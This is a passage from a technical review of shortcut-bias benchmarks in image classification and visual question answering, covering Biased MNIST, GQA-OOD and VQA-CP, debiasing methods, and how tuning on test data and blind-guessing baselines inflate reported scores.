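which is 9 at a p_bias of 0.5, 21 at 0.7 and 81 at 0.9. Raising the strength therefore makes the shortcut more reliable and removes most of the images that contradict it. The sweep can't separate these two effects. A tester could do so by keeping p_bias fixed and generating a larger training set, which would add conflicting images without changing how well the variables predict the digit.

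### More recent results

The scores for version 1 are for methods from 2022 or earlier, tested on one small network. Newer results on either version are hard to find, partly because other datasets have similar names. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2026), for example, reports results on "BiasedMNIST", but the only bias variable in that dataset is the background colour, as in the dataset of Bahng and colleagues. The paper's method, BISE, searches for a less biased subnetwork inside a trained standard model. At a bias strength of 0.999, the standard model scored 10% on the unbiased test set and the subnetwork scored 15.7%. A comparison method with access to unbiased training data also failed to find a subnetwork that performed well.

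*Multi Attribute Bias Mitigation via Representation Learning* tests its method on FB-CMNIST, another digit dataset. Unbiased accuracy was 96.1% at a bias strength of 0.90, 91.5% at 0.95 and 74.6% at 0.99. These scores don't establish whether this newer method would do better on version 1 than Learning from Failure, which achieved 56.6% there. They are much higher even though each bias in FB-CMNIST is stronger, but the images, the biases and the networks all differ. A fair comparison would require running both methods on the same images, with the same network and an equally thorough search for settings.

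## Running VQA models and debiasing methods on GQA-OOD

Kervadec and colleagues trained seven models on GQA's balanced training set, and all seven did worse on rare answers than on common ones. Two of the models don't use the image: a baseline that always gives the most common training answer for the question type, and an LSTM, a network that processes the question word by word. BUTD, BAN4 and MCAN also use the objects that a detector finds in the image. MMN adds small modules for separate reasoning steps, and LXMERT is first trained on about 9 million image-text pairs. The table gives their accuracy on GQA as a whole and on the tail and head of GQA-OOD's testdev split.

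| Model | GQA | Tail | Head | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 27.0% | 17.8% | 24.1% | 35.4% |
| LSTM | 39.1% | 24.0% | 34.8% | 45.0% |
| BUTD | 51.6% | 42.1% | 49.1% | 16.6% |
| MCAN | 56.3% | 46.5% | 53.4% | 14.8% |
| BAN4 | 54.7% | 47.2% | 51.9% | 9.9% |
| MMN | 59.6% | 48.0% | 55.5% | 15.6% |
| LXMERT | 59.6% | 49.8% | 57.7% | 15.9% |

LXMERT's tail accuracy is about 10 points below its accuracy on GQA, but only about half of that drop comes from tail answers being rare. On all GQA-OOD questions, head and tail together, it scored 54.6%, which is already about 5 points below its GQA accuracy. Those 5 points therefore come from GQA-OOD's selection of questions, which has a larger share of open ones.

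The stronger models were more accurate on both head and tail answers. LXMERT beat BUTD by 7.7 points on the tail and 8.6 on the head, so the relative gap between head and tail hardly changed. BAN4 has the smallest gap, partly because its head accuracy is lower than MCAN's. It beats MCAN on the tail by only 0.7 points, well within the sampling error of the testdev split.

MMN and LXMERT are level on GQA, but on GQA-OOD MMN is 1.8 points behind on the tail and 2.2 points behind on the head. Kervadec and colleagues write that MMN struggles more with rare answers than LXMERT does, but if the difference is real at all, MMN struggles more with GQA-OOD's questions in general.

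### A model with perfect vision

A model that calls a blue rose red may have learned to favour common answers, or it may have failed to make out the colour and guessed. To see how much such errors depend on vision, Kervadec and colleagues trained a smaller version of LXMERT on GQA's scene graph annotations instead of images, so that it didn't have to recognise anything. They could score it only on the validation split, because GQA doesn't publish these annotations for testdev.

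When the tail threshold α was lowered to leave only the rarest answers, this model's accuracy hardly fell, but the ordinary models' tail accuracy dropped to about 30 points below their overall accuracy.

Kervadec, Jaunet and colleagues (2021), in *How Transferable are Reasoning Patterns in VQA?*, examined the perfect-vision model more closely. It answered 91.5% of GQA's validation questions correctly, compared with 61.7% for a network of the same design that used an ordinary object detector. They also took a network trained on the annotations and, without retraining it, gave it object classes predicted by a detector. Its accuracy was 58.8%. They argue that noisy vision is the main reason VQA models fall back on statistical shortcuts. When the detector misses the object in question, a model has to guess even if its reasoning is perfect.

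A small calculation, which isn't from either paper, shows how poor vision alone could produce a tail gap. In the invented rose group from earlier, 60% of the roses are red, 25% white, 10% yellow and 5% blue. Suppose a detector reports the true colour 70% of the time and each of the other three colours 10% of the time. If $r$ is the reported colour, the probability of each answer $a$ is

$$P(a \mid r) \propto P(a)\,P(r \mid a) .$$

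When the detector reports blue, red gets 0.60 × 0.10 = 0.060 and blue gets 0.05 × 0.70 = 0.035, so the best answer is "red". A model that always picks the most probable answer is right about 80% of the red roses, 70% of the white and yellow ones, and none of the blue ones. At α = 1.2, its head accuracy is 80% and its tail accuracy is 61%.

If the detector is right 90% of the time instead, with the errors again spread evenly, the best answer is always the reported colour, and accuracy is 90% for every colour. The gap disappears although the model still expects most roses to be red. Clear evidence would override a preference for common answers, so the perfect-vision model's flat curve can't show that the model has no such preference. It does show that GQA's uneven training answers don't by themselves make a network fail on rare ones. Kervadec, Jaunet and colleagues conjecture that the model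 comes closer to real reasoning, though they admit they have no formal proof.

The annotations also give the perfect-vision model the exact words that the scorer accepts, because GQA's program took its answers from the same scene graphs. One tail question asks which kind of clothing is white, and the official answer is "glove". Five models answered "coat", one "jacket" and one "shirt", while the perfect-vision model had an object labelled as a white glove in its input. Wrong labels and near-synonyms probably affect the tail more than the head, and they can't lower this model's accuracy in the same way. Some of the difference between the two curves may therefore come from flaws in the data.

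Kervadec, Jaunet and colleagues then tried to transfer what the perfect-vision model had learned by copying its parameters into a new network, adding fresh layers to process detector output, and training the network on ordinary images. On testdev, accuracy rose 5.6 points on the tail, from 42.9% to 48.5%, and 6.0 points on the head, from 49.5% to 55.5%. The relative gap shrank only from 15.4% to 14.4%, although they describe the gain as particularly high on rare answers.

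Starting with clean input made the network better at answering questions in general. The improvement is weaker evidence that noisy vision makes networks depend on answer frequencies, since reducing that dependence should have raised accuracy more on the tail than on the head. Large-scale LXMERT-style pretraining without any transfer improved the same small network almost as much, to 47.5% on the tail and 54.7% on the head. Adding the transfer to this pretraining raised each score by less than one more point.

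### Is a correct rare answer a sign of reasoning?

Kervadec and colleagues define reasoning in VQA as "algebraically manipulating words and visual objects to answer a new question". Reasoning can't be observed directly, so they use a proxy. A model counts as reasoning when it correctly gives a rare answer, and as following a bias when it wrongly gives a common answer to a question whose correct answer is rare. For this proxy, they treat answers whose counts are between 0.7 and 1.2 times the group's mean as borderline.

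The LSTM is a simple test of the proxy because it doesn't use the image. It still answered 24.0% of the tail questions correctly. The proxy's threshold is stricter than the one behind that figure, but a model clearly doesn't have to manipulate visual objects to get a rare answer right. Even the baseline that gives the most common answer for each broad type of question, such as colour, got 17.8%, because that answer can be rare for a particular subject.

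By this proxy, LXMERT seems to reason on questions with two possible answers, such as "Is the shirt brown or blue?", and to follow biases mostly on open questions and comparisons. This difference could come partly from luck. A model that guessed at random would get half of the two-option tail questions right, and each correct answer would count as reasoning. With ten options, it would be right only a tenth of the time. A fairer comparison would subtract the score that a model without the image gets on each question type.

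The label for bias has the opposite fault, because a common wrong answer may be a reasonable guess when the model can't recognize what is in the image. LXMERT's other errors suggest that recognition is a large part of the problem. On 10.5% of the validation questions, the correct answer was common but LXMERT gave a borderline or rare one, which a preference for common answers within the group can't explain.

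The proxy also leaves out most correct answers. LXMERT correctly gave a common answer to 30.0% of the validation questions, and the proxy can't distinguish the answers that relied on the image from those LXMERT would have given without it. The proxy counted 11.6% of the questions as reasoning. Tail accuracy is better suited to comparing models than to measuring how often a model reasons.

### RUBi, bias product and learned-mixin

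If models miss rare answers because they favor common ones, removing that preference during training should improve accuracy on the tail. Kervadec and colleagues tested three explicit debiasing methods that try to do this, each applied to BUTD. One was RUBi, which adds a branch that predicts the answer from the question alone. The other two come from *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer, 2019).

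Bias product combines two sets of probabilities during training. The main network gives each answer $a$ a probability $p(a)$, and a bias-only model, which knows nothing about the image, gives it $b(a)$. Training adjusts the main network to reduce the loss on their product:

$$\hat p(a) \propto p(a)\, b(a) .$$

On GQA, Kervadec and colleagues took $b$ from the answer frequencies in each local group. In the rose group, if the main network gave all four colours the same probability, the combined probability of the correct answer would be 0.6 for a red rose but only 0.05 for a blue one. The large loss on blue roses pushes the network to learn what they look like. At test time, the main network runs alone, without $b$.

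Learned-mixin, or LM, lets the network decide how much the bias should count for each question $x$. It computes a weight $g(x)$ and uses

$$\hat p(a) \propto p(a)\, b(a)^{g(x)} .$$

This is bias product when $g(x) = 1$ and ordinary training when $g(x) = 0$. Because the network could learn a weight close to zero, which would effectively turn off debiasing, Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer add a penalty on the entropy of the bias term. Entropy is highest when all answers are equally probable, as they are at a weight of zero, so the penalty pushes the weight away from zero. Kervadec and colleagues left the penalty out because they got better results on GQA without it.

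| Method | Tail | Head |
|---|---|---|
| BUTD | 42.1% | 49.1% |
| with RUBi | 35.7% | 40.8% |
| with RUBi, question branch kept | 42.1% | 49.4% |
| with learned-mixin | 32.2% | 35.9% |
| with bias product | 30.8% | 34.5% |

None of the methods raised tail accuracy. With bias product, BUTD gave over a quarter fewer correct answers on both the tail and the head. With learned-mixin, it scored 39.7% on all of GQA, barely above the 39.1% scored by the LSTM that gets no image. Yet RUBi and learned-mixin had both improved BUTD's score on VQA-CP, the benchmark with rearranged answers. The next section discusses this contrast.

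Removing a preference for common answers shouldn't cause losses this large. In the rose example, a model that treated all colours as equally likely would always give the colour the 70% detector reported. Its head accuracy would fall from 80% to 70%, but its tail accuracy would rise from 61% to 70%. In the tests, accuracy on the rarest validation answers barely changed, while accuracy on common ones fell. Kervadec and colleagues conclude that the methods keep a model from learning salient patterns in the training data, but don't necessarily help it learn the subtler ones it needs.

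Small local groups may explain some of the damage from bias product, though this explanation isn't from the paper. *Reassessing Evaluation Practices in Visual Question Answering* (Agrawal, Kajić and colleagues, 2022) reports that GQA's training set has 943,000 questions. Shrestha and colleagues count 133,328 local groups, so a group has about seven questions on average. If every question in a group has the same answer, the bias-only model gives that answer a probability of 1. The combined prediction is then correct whatever the main network does, so the main network learns nothing from the group.

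Keeping RUBi's question branch at test time restored BUTD's accuracy on both the tail and the head. The branch sees only the question, so it can't have helped by recognising what was in the image. It probably supplied information that the main network hadn't had to learn during training, such as that a question about colour should be answered with a colour. On Biased MNIST, RUBi's main network also seemed to depend on a branch that was missing at test time. A method that suppresses the whole link between question and answer removes useful associations along with misleading ones.

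### Four ways to define the groups

Explicit methods require specifying which groups to treat equally, and there is no obvious choice for GQA. Using the BUTD architecture, Shrestha and colleagues tried grouping the training questions in four ways: by whether the answer belonged to the head or the tail, by question type (GQA's global group), by answer, and by local group. The table gives the mean of head and tail accuracy, which was 44.8% for the standard model.

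| Method | Head or tail (2 groups) | Question type (115) | Answer (1,833) | Local group (133,328) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group upweighting | 43.3% | 26.4% | 26.0% | 24.2% |
| Group DRO | 46.9% | 10.8% | 28.6% | 19.4% |
| RUBi | 44.1% | 5.6% | – | 22.6% |
| Learning Not to Learn | 42.9% | 32.4% | – | 10.7% |
| IRMv1 | 47.2% | 40.4% | 35.8% | 33.8% |

With two groups, IRMv1 gained 2.4 points and Group DRO gained 2.1, while the other three methods lost a little. With more groups, every method lost heavily. RUBi and Learning Not to Learn have no results for the answer labels, where neither method would make sense. RUBi's extra branch would receive the answer it was supposed to predict, and Learning Not to Learn would train the network to remove information about that answer.

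Shrestha and colleagues conclude that explicit methods fail to scale to many groups. But the number of groups can't be the whole explanation, because RUBi and Group DRO did worse with 115 groups than with 133,328. The groupings also differ in what a method balances. If each local group counts as one group, as the number 133,328 suggests, upweighting gives roses as much weight as violets, but red roses still outnumber blue ones twelve to one. Weighting by answer doesn't help much either. "Red" is a common answer overall, so a red violet would get little weight even though GQA-OOD puts such cases in the tail.

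Only the head and tail labels match the imbalance that the test measures. They are also the least realistic, because they apply the test's own definition of a rare answer to the training data, and that definition isn't available outside a benchmark. Labeling everything that might matter leaves most groups with too few examples to learn from. None of the four label choices covers objects that often appear together, which Shrestha and colleagues list among the biases in the data.

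The two implicit methods don't require this choice. Spectral decoupling scored 46.9% and Learning from Failure 45.1%, gains of 2.1 and 0.3 points. All the small gains in this experiment are uncertain, because Shrestha and colleagues ran each method once and chose its settings by training on a tenth of the data. In Kervadec and colleagues' tests, BUTD's accuracy had a standard deviation of about 1 point between runs. If the same is true here, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, so a gain of 2 points could easily be chance, but the losses of 10 points or more are too large to be explained that way.

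In their main comparison, Shrestha and colleagues average over all four groupings, which gives Group DRO 26.4%, 18 points below the standard model. That is the accuracy to expect from picking a grouping at random. With the head and tail labels alone, Group DRO and spectral decoupling score the same.

### Vision-language models and altered images

The models above choose from a fixed list of answers and date from 2021 or earlier. Large vision-language models, which answer in free text, have since replaced them in much of VQA, but published GQA-OOD scores for models from 2025 or 2026 are hard to find. The closest recent tests use images altered to contradict common knowledge.

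*Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang et al., 2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4.1 on altered pictures, such as a chicken with three legs or an Adidas-like logo with four stripes. On 66 unaltered images, all five models named and counted everything correctly. On the altered ones, their average accuracy was 17.05%, and about 76% of their answers matched common knowledge instead of the picture. They counted legs correctly for only 1% of the birds and 2.5% of the mammals that had an extra leg.

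A year later, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *CounterCount*. They made 554 pairs of images that differ in one countable part, such as a rabbit with two ears and the same rabbit with four, and asked 16 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, to choose the right count from four options.

| | Normal images | Altered images |
|---|---|---|
| People | 98.9% | 97.5% |
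| Average of 16 models | 91.6% | 49.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9% | 47.5% |

Gemma-4-31B, an open-weight model, had the best result on altered images, at 64.6%. The models averaged 46.8% when they had to write the number themselves, so giving them four options made little difference. The improvement over the earlier test's 17% doesn't measure a year's progress, because the images differ as well as the models. Accuracy on *CounterCount* ranged from 20% on bugs to 82% on housing.

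The cause of an error is easier to find with pairs of images than with GQA-OOD. A photograph of a blue rose may also be darker or more cluttered than one of a red rose, whereas the two rabbits share their background, lighting and viewpoint. The conflict is also much stronger in the pairs, because a white rose can belong to GQA-OOD's tail but no ordinary photograph shows a rabbit with four ears. A 42-point drop on such images therefore doesn't measure the same difficulty as LXMERT's 8-point gap.

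Of the errors on altered images, 77% gave the usual count. Alzahrani and colleagues argue that poor counting would have produced a spread of wrong numbers, so the models must be relying on what they know about the subject. But, as in the rose calculation, a model that can't count the ears reliably would also do best to guess two, because rabbits have two. Counting ability also seems to matter, since accuracy on altered images fell from 69% when the correct count was two to 20% when it was seven or more.

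Their other experiments are better evidence that prior knowledge gets in the way. They kept the counted parts sharp and blurred everything else, which made the subject harder to recognise without hiding the answer. Accuracy rose by 4.3 points, although removing detail from the rest of the picture shouldn't help if weak vision were the only problem. In the earlier test, Vo and colleagues masked out the background completely, and accuracy rose by 21 points. Alzahrani and colleagues also examined the internal activations of some of the models and found that they partly contained the information needed for the correct count. When a model gave the usual count instead, its attention to the counted parts was weaker, and strengthening that attention reduced the bias.

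These findings differ from the explanation based on the perfect-vision model. In the older VQA models, the detector often missed the relevant object, so the network couldn't reason about it. The newer models receive at least some of the evidence but don't use it. Better vision should therefore help the older models but may not be enough for the newer ones.

Simple remedies had limited effect. A warning that some images were digitally altered raised the average to 53.8%. Letting the model reason at length before answering added 3.8 points, but Alzahrani and colleagues tried this on only four open models and switched reasoning off in the main test. The two commercial models might have done better with reasoning on. Vo and colleagues found that accuracy rose to about 40% as reasoning got longer, then declined.

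Tasks other than counting are affected too. In *OODBench* (2026), GPT-4o, now an old model, scored 86.7% on ordinary test images and 74.9% and 58.9% on two sets of out-of-distribution images.

### Scoring a model that never trained on GQA

Running one of these newer models on GQA-OOD is easy, but the result would be harder to interpret than BUTD's. The head and tail come from answer counts in GQA. BUTD learned from GQA's training set, so those counts roughly describe its training data. If a model was trained on a large part of the web, an answer from GQA's tail may be quite common in its training data. A small gap between head and tail accuracy could then mean only that GQA's rare answers weren't rare in that data. Agrawal and colleagues note that out-of-distribution data is hard to define for models with such massive training sets.

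A tester could ask the model each question without the image and count an answer as rare if the model seldom gives it. Rarity would then be based on the model's own answers instead of the answer frequencies in GQA. Altered images, such as those showing animals with an extra leg, also avoid relying on GQA's frequencies, because such animals are rare in any collection of photographs.

The style of the questions also affects accuracy. Agrawal and colleagues trained a model called ViLBERT on human-written questions and tested it on GQA. When the correct answer was "chair", its accuracy was 48% on the familiar kind of question and 38% on GQA's. The training questions mostly asked what someone was sitting on, while GQA asks what kind of furniture something is. A drop like this lowers the scores from which a tester computes the gap, even though rare answers don't cause it.

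The test images may also have been in the model's training data. ALBEF, the other model that Agrawal and colleagues studied, was pretrained on data that included Visual Genome, the source of GQA's scene graphs. Kervadec and colleagues removed such an overlap for LXMERT, but outsiders can't do this for a commercial model and usually can't check which images it was trained on. Training on a test image is less of a problem than training on its question and answer, but all of these have been public for years. A model that had memorised the answer "blue" for one particular rose would appear to have overcome the bias.

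Free-form answers are also hard to score automatically. The usual scoring accepts only GQA's own wording, so "on table" is marked wrong if the official answer is "table". When human raters judged ViLBERT's answers instead, its accuracy rose by up to 33.5%, depending on the dataset. Agrawal and colleagues had built one version of the model that picks from a fixed list of answers and another that writes its own. The fixed-list version usually scored higher under automatic scoring, but the free-form version scored higher on all the test sets when people rated the answers.

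BUTD can learn GQA's preferred words from the training set, but a model that never trained on GQA may answer with a synonym. As with "bike" and "bicycle", this could lower its accuracy more on the tail than on the head. Counting questions largely avoid the problem because their answers are numbers. Alzahrani and colleagues extract the number from each response with a simple text pattern, and if there are several numbers, they ask the same model which one is its answer. For a question such as "What is the man on?", a tester would need to use human raters or a list of accepted synonyms for both the head and the tail.

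## How tuning and knowledge of the test set inflate results

Learned-mixin made BUTD less accurate on GQA-OOD, but it had raised the same network's score by about 12 points on VQA-CP, an older benchmark. A method can make such gains on VQA-CP without using the image better, because researchers know in advance how the test answers differ from the training answers, and the benchmark has no validation set for choosing a method's settings.

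### How VQA-CP splits its questions

VQA-CP stands for "VQA under changing priors". Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*. They pooled the training and validation questions of an existing dataset and split them again. First, they grouped questions with the same opening words and the same correct answer. For example, "What color is the dog?" and "What color is the plate?" go in the same group if both answers are white, but not if one is white and the other black. They then assigned each whole group to training or testing, choosing groups so that almost every word in the test questions also occurs in training. Version 2, which all the results below use, has about 438,000 training questions and 220,000 test questions.

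This procedure roughly inverts the answer frequencies. If the "no" answers to questions beginning "Is the person" go into the training set, the "yes" answers go into the test set. Always giving the most common training answer for a question's opening words therefore scored only 8.8%, and it scored above 0% because several people answered each question and sometimes disagreed. MCB, which won a 2016 VQA competition, scored 59.7% on the ordinary split and 36.3% on VQA-CP.

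That drop was good evidence that VQA models relied on answer frequencies. But a high score on VQA-CP is much weaker evidence that a model has stopped relying on them. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* showed this in 2020 by examining how researchers used the benchmark.

### Three faults in its use

Teney and colleagues found that most methods exploited knowledge of how the split was constructed. Many weakened the link between a question's wording and its answer, and one used the same annotations that were used to create the split. Such methods might not reduce bias from other sources, such as objects that often appear together. A network can also score well by avoiding answers that were common in training, but only because the test set inverts their frequencies.

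Most researchers also chose their settings on the test set. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer chose the weight of learned-mixin's entropy penalty this way, and in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* they call this "an important caveat". The penalty raised the score from 48.8% to 52.0%. Others tuned on held-out training questions, but these have the same answer frequencies as the rest of the training set, so tuning on them doesn't measure how a setting will perform when those frequencies change.

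Finally, researchers usually retrained a method on VQA v2, the dataset behind VQA-CP, before measuring its ordinary accuracy, so they tested a different model from the one trained on VQA-CP. VQA v2 pairs each question with two similar images that have different answers, so "yes" and "no" are about equally common. A method that learns to avoid common answers has much less to avoid there, so it can look harmless even if the model trained on VQA-CP has become much worse on ordinary questions.

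### What blind guessing can achieve

To show how far these practices can raise a score, Teney and colleagues built several deliberately crude baselines. One ignores the image and reads only the opening words of the question. If $H_{t,a}$ is the number of times answer $a$ occurs in training for opening words $t$, it draws its answer at random with probability

$$P(a \mid t) \propto \frac{1}{H_{t,a}} .$$

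If 90% of the training answers to questions with the same opening words are "yes" and 10% are "no", it answers "no" 90% of the time. It leaves out very rare answers, which would otherwise get very high probabilities.

Another baseline gives the second-ranked answer of a trained BUTD network instead of the top one. A third, the random-image penalty, is closer to published methods. During training, it pairs questions with the wrong images and penalises the network for still favouring the correct answer. The first four columns of scores are for the VQA-CP test set, and the last is for 8,000 questions held out from the VQA-CP training set.

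| Method | Yes/no | Number | Other | All | Held-out training questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BUTD | 43.0% | 12.2% | 44.0% | 38.8% | 64.7% |
| RUBi | 68.7% | 20.3% | 43.2% | 47.1% | – |
| Learned-mixin with penalty | 72.6% | 31.1% | 47.0% | 52.0% | – |
| Inverted random guessing | 83.3% | 49.3% | 0.02% | 31.8% | 24.4% |
| BUTD, second choice | 82.4% | 27.6% | 22.3% | 40.6% | 30.9% |
| BUTD, random-image penalty | 83.9% | 41.6% | 44.2% | 55.4% | 54.2% |

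Inverted guessing beat every published method in the comparison on yes/no and number questions. It failed on other questions because they have too many possible answers.

Judging from the overall scores, about 29% of the test questions have yes/no answers, 15% have numbers and 56% have something else. Yes/no and number questions then account for about 87% of learned-mixin's lead over BUTD. A system that guessed blindly on those questions and used an ordinary BUTD for the rest could score about 56%, more than any method in the table. It would be easy to build, since Teney and colleagues note that a simple classifier can tell the three kinds of question apart more than 99% of the time.

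Learned-mixin was tuned on the test set. By the same calculation, nearly four-fifths of its gain from the entropy penalty came from number questions, where accuracy rose from 14.6% to 31.1%. When retrained on VQA v2, the version with the penalty scored 56.4%, compared with 63.3% without it.

Retraining hid much of the damage done by the random-image penalty. At the strength that gave the best overall test score, accuracy on questions held out from the training set was 10.5 points below BUTD's. After retraining on VQA v2, the loss was only 2.7 points. A weaker penalty, chosen for its test score on the "other" questions, gained 2.0 points on them and lost 2.3 points on held-out questions of the same kind. Teney and colleagues take the small loss as a sign that generalisation may have improved, but since the gain and loss are about equal, the penalty could also have just traded accuracy on the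 held-out questions for accuracy on the test set.

### High on one benchmark, low on another

If a method's gain comes from the way one benchmark inverts its answers, the gain should disappear on a benchmark without that inversion. In Kervadec and colleagues' comparison, learned-mixin had the highest score on VQA-CP, 52.0%, but scored 32.2% on GQA-OOD's tail, 10 points below BUTD. RUBi showed the same pattern with smaller differences, scoring 4.1 points above BUTD on VQA-CP and 6.4 points below it on the tail.

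The learned-mixin results come from two versions of the method. The VQA-CP score matches the published result with the entropy penalty, while the GQA-OOD score is for the version without it. The penalty helped on VQA-CP, where researchers tuned it on the test set, but lowered performance on GQA. The two benchmarks also differ in their questions and in how the bias-only model estimates answer frequencies, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the VQA-CP gain came from tuning alone.

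### Attention to random image regions

Another group of methods seemed less open to this criticism because they aimed to improve how a model uses the image. Two of them, HINT and SCR, train a network to be most sensitive to the regions that people consider important for the answer, and both had raised accuracy on VQA-CP by 8 to 10 points. In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) repeated the training with the wrong regions. In one version they inverted the importance scores, so the network learned to rely on irrelevant regions, and in two others they assigned the scores at random. The table gives accuracy on VQA-CP, averaged over five runs.

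| Regions emphasised in training | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| None (BUTD) | 40.1% | 40.1% |
| Relevant | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Irrelevant | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random, fixed | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| Random, redrawn on every pass through the data | 48.1% | 49.2% |

The choice of regions changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points, and the differences between variants were not statistically significant. Training on relevant regions made the networks somewhat better at finding them, but the region that most influenced a correct answer was among the three most relevant in only 30% of cases for HINT and 20% for SCR.

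Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan argue that the methods help by making the network rely less on the training frequencies. HINT lowered accuracy on the training questions from 84.0% to 73.9%, and both methods lowered accuracy on VQA v2 from 64.4% to 61.3%. To test this explanation, they replaced the region scores with a loss that pushes the network's score for every answer, right or wrong, towards zero. With this loss applied to a fixed 1% of the training data, accuracy on VQA-CP was 48.9%.

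Teney and colleagues point to another possible source of the gain. Only some of the training questions have human annotations of important regions, and the answers to these questions are distributed more like those in the test set. Training on this subset could help even if the regions are random. But the zeroing loss still reached 48.2% when applied to the whole training set, so a gain of this size doesn't require training only on that subset.

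### Do Biased MNIST and GQA-OOD avoid these faults?

GQA-OOD's design avoids some of these problems. Its validation set contains rare answers, so researchers can tune settings without using the test questions. They also train every model on GQA's ordinary training set and test it on both head and tail questions without retraining, so any loss of ordinary accuracy lowers the head score.

Inverted guessing would also achieve little. Suppose the training colours in the invented group of roses have the same proportions as the test colours. Guessing in proportion to those frequencies would be right on 60% of head questions and about 19% of tail questions. Inverting the frequencies would raise the tail score only to 21% and reduce the head score to about 5%. A method that exploited the position of the head/tail threshold could do better on the tail, as always answering "white" did in the earlier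 example, but it would get no head questions right.

In the Biased MNIST test set, the biases are absent rather than reversed. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026), a study of models that learn from preference comparisons, explains why this helps. When correlations reverse, a model that has learned the shortcut backwards gets credit for it, but when they are absent, a shortcut in either direction only adds noise. On the unbiased test images, a network that always avoided the digit tied to an image's colour would get 10% right, the same as a network that always chose that digit.

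With both datasets, a tester can still tune on the same kind of shift that the test contains. For Biased MNIST, Shrestha and colleagues tuned on a validation set with the same p_bias as the test set. For GQA-OOD, they chose settings by the mean of head and tail accuracy, which is also the score they reported. This is fairer than tuning on the test examples, but outside a benchmark the tester may not know which correlations will change.

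Tuning on an unbiased validation set also makes it harder to separate explicit from implicit methods, because building such a set requires knowing the bias variables and balancing them. *Gradient Extrapolation for Debiased Representation Learning* (2025) therefore distinguishes methods that use bias labels only to choose settings from methods that never use them, and describes the second case as more realistic and harder. Learning from Failure received no bias labels during training on Biased MNIST, but its 56.6% result depended on settings chosen with an unbiased validation set.

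### Choosing among nine settings

Shrestha and colleagues tested how much the tuning data matters. For each method on CelebA and Biased MNIST, they trained nine models, combining three learning rates with three strengths of weight decay. Then, for each of seven values of $k$ from −1 to 2, they chose the model with the highest weighted validation accuracy $A(k)$ and evaluated it on the test set. Changing $k$ requires no additional training because it only reweights accuracies already measured.

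On CelebA, blond men have 91% of the weight at $k = -1$ but about 0.02% at $k = 2$, where a model could misclassify all of them with almost no drop in its score. The choice of $k$ affected test accuracy on blond men much more than on the other three groups. Accuracy on blond men varied the most for Group upweighting, Group DRO and RUBi, although they were among the best methods on CelebA when tuned for unbiased accuracy. It varied the least for Learning Not to Learn and IRMv1, but neither improved on the standard model, so their stability is of little use.

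According to the main text, a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 0.00001 worked best for all methods on Biased MNIST, though the appendix lists group upweighting as an exception. Other settings reduced accuracy on both aligned and conflicting images, so a biased validation set might have led to the same choice. The conclusion that methods are highly sensitive to the tuning distribution rests mainly on the CelebA results.

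Good settings also didn't carry over from one dataset to another. For group upweighting and Group DRO, the learning rate chosen on Biased MNIST was 100 times higher than on CelebA, and the weight decay was 10,000 times lower. Both methods usually need a low learning rate and high weight decay. Shrestha and colleagues suggest that when several biases are present, the networks are most accurate with settings that favor learning the biases.

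The experiment varied only the learning rate and weight decay, but settings specific to one method can matter just as much. Nam and colleagues fixed $\gamma$, which sets how strongly Learning from Failure exaggerates the bias, at 0.7 without explaining how to tune it. Using that value, Shrestha and colleagues could not reproduce the published CelebA result and instead got the one described earlier, with high accuracy only on blond men. Both teams used a ResNet-18, so the network is unlikely to explain the difference.

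The best value of $\gamma$ found in the search was 0.1 for CelebA, 0.5 for Biased MNIST and 0.7 for GQA-OOD. At $\gamma = 0.7$, an image that the first network classifies with a probability of 0.9 has 4.7 times the gradient multiplier of an image with a probability of 0.1. At $\gamma = 0.1$, the ratio is only 1.2, so the first network hardly exaggerates the bias. With the tuned settings on CelebA, accuracy on blond men was 46.1%, and mean per-group accuracy was 77.8%, below the standard model's 80.3%. A tester who used the published default without tuning it, or reused a value from another dataset, could reach a very different conclusion about the same method.

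The rule for choosing settings also affects the results. *Improving Evaluation of Debiasing in Image Classification* (2022) compared ordinary validation accuracy with a score based on aligned and conflicting examples. Averaged over nine debiasing methods, choosing settings by the second score gave better debiasing and fairness results.

### A tuning protocol

On both datasets, a tester can find out how much a method depends on knowing the shift by choosing its settings twice, once with that knowledge and once without.

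| Purpose | Biased MNIST | GQA-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Choose settings without knowing the shift | new images with the training p_bias | questions held out from GQA's training set |
| Choose settings knowing the shift | unbiased validation set | head and tail of the validation split |
| Report the result | unbiased test set | head and tail of testdev |

Before training, the tester should decide which data to use for each purpose, which score to use for choosing settings, which settings to try and which bias variables to label. The standard model needs as thorough a search as the debiasing methods, or some of the methods' gain may come from extra tuning. The tester should not use the final test data to choose settings. If nine settings each had a true accuracy of 50% on GQA-OOD's testdev tail and made independent errors, the best measured score would exceed 50% by about 2.3 points on average.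 The real inflation would be smaller because models that answer the same questions make similar errors.

On Biased MNIST, the tester can balance one variable in the validation set and leave the other six biased, which imitates someone who knows about only one bias. The tester should also use training sets that range from strongly biased to unbiased. *Towards Real-world Debiasing* (2024) recommends including unbiased training data because in practice nobody knows how biased the data are. It reports severe drops in performance on such data for existing methods of the same type as Learning from Failure. On GQA-OOD, the tester can score the chosen model at several values of α.

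A useful control for explicit methods, suggested by the regions experiment, is to shuffle the bias labels among the training images and train again. If the gain remains, the information in the labels didn't cause it. Teney and colleagues also recommend checking that a penalty's effect grows with its strength, and repeating runs with different random seeds when the differences are small.

Shrestha and colleagues ask researchers to state whether they used the test distribution to choose a model. A report should also give the settings tried and chosen, the number of runs, and any use of bias labels, even if only for tuning. It should measure accuracy on the training set and on held-out data with the same biases using the same trained model that produced the test score, because retraining can hide a drop in accuracy. If the tester chose settings once with knowledge of the shift and once without,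 the report should give both test scores, even if only one beats the standard model.

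## From test results to claims about deployed systems

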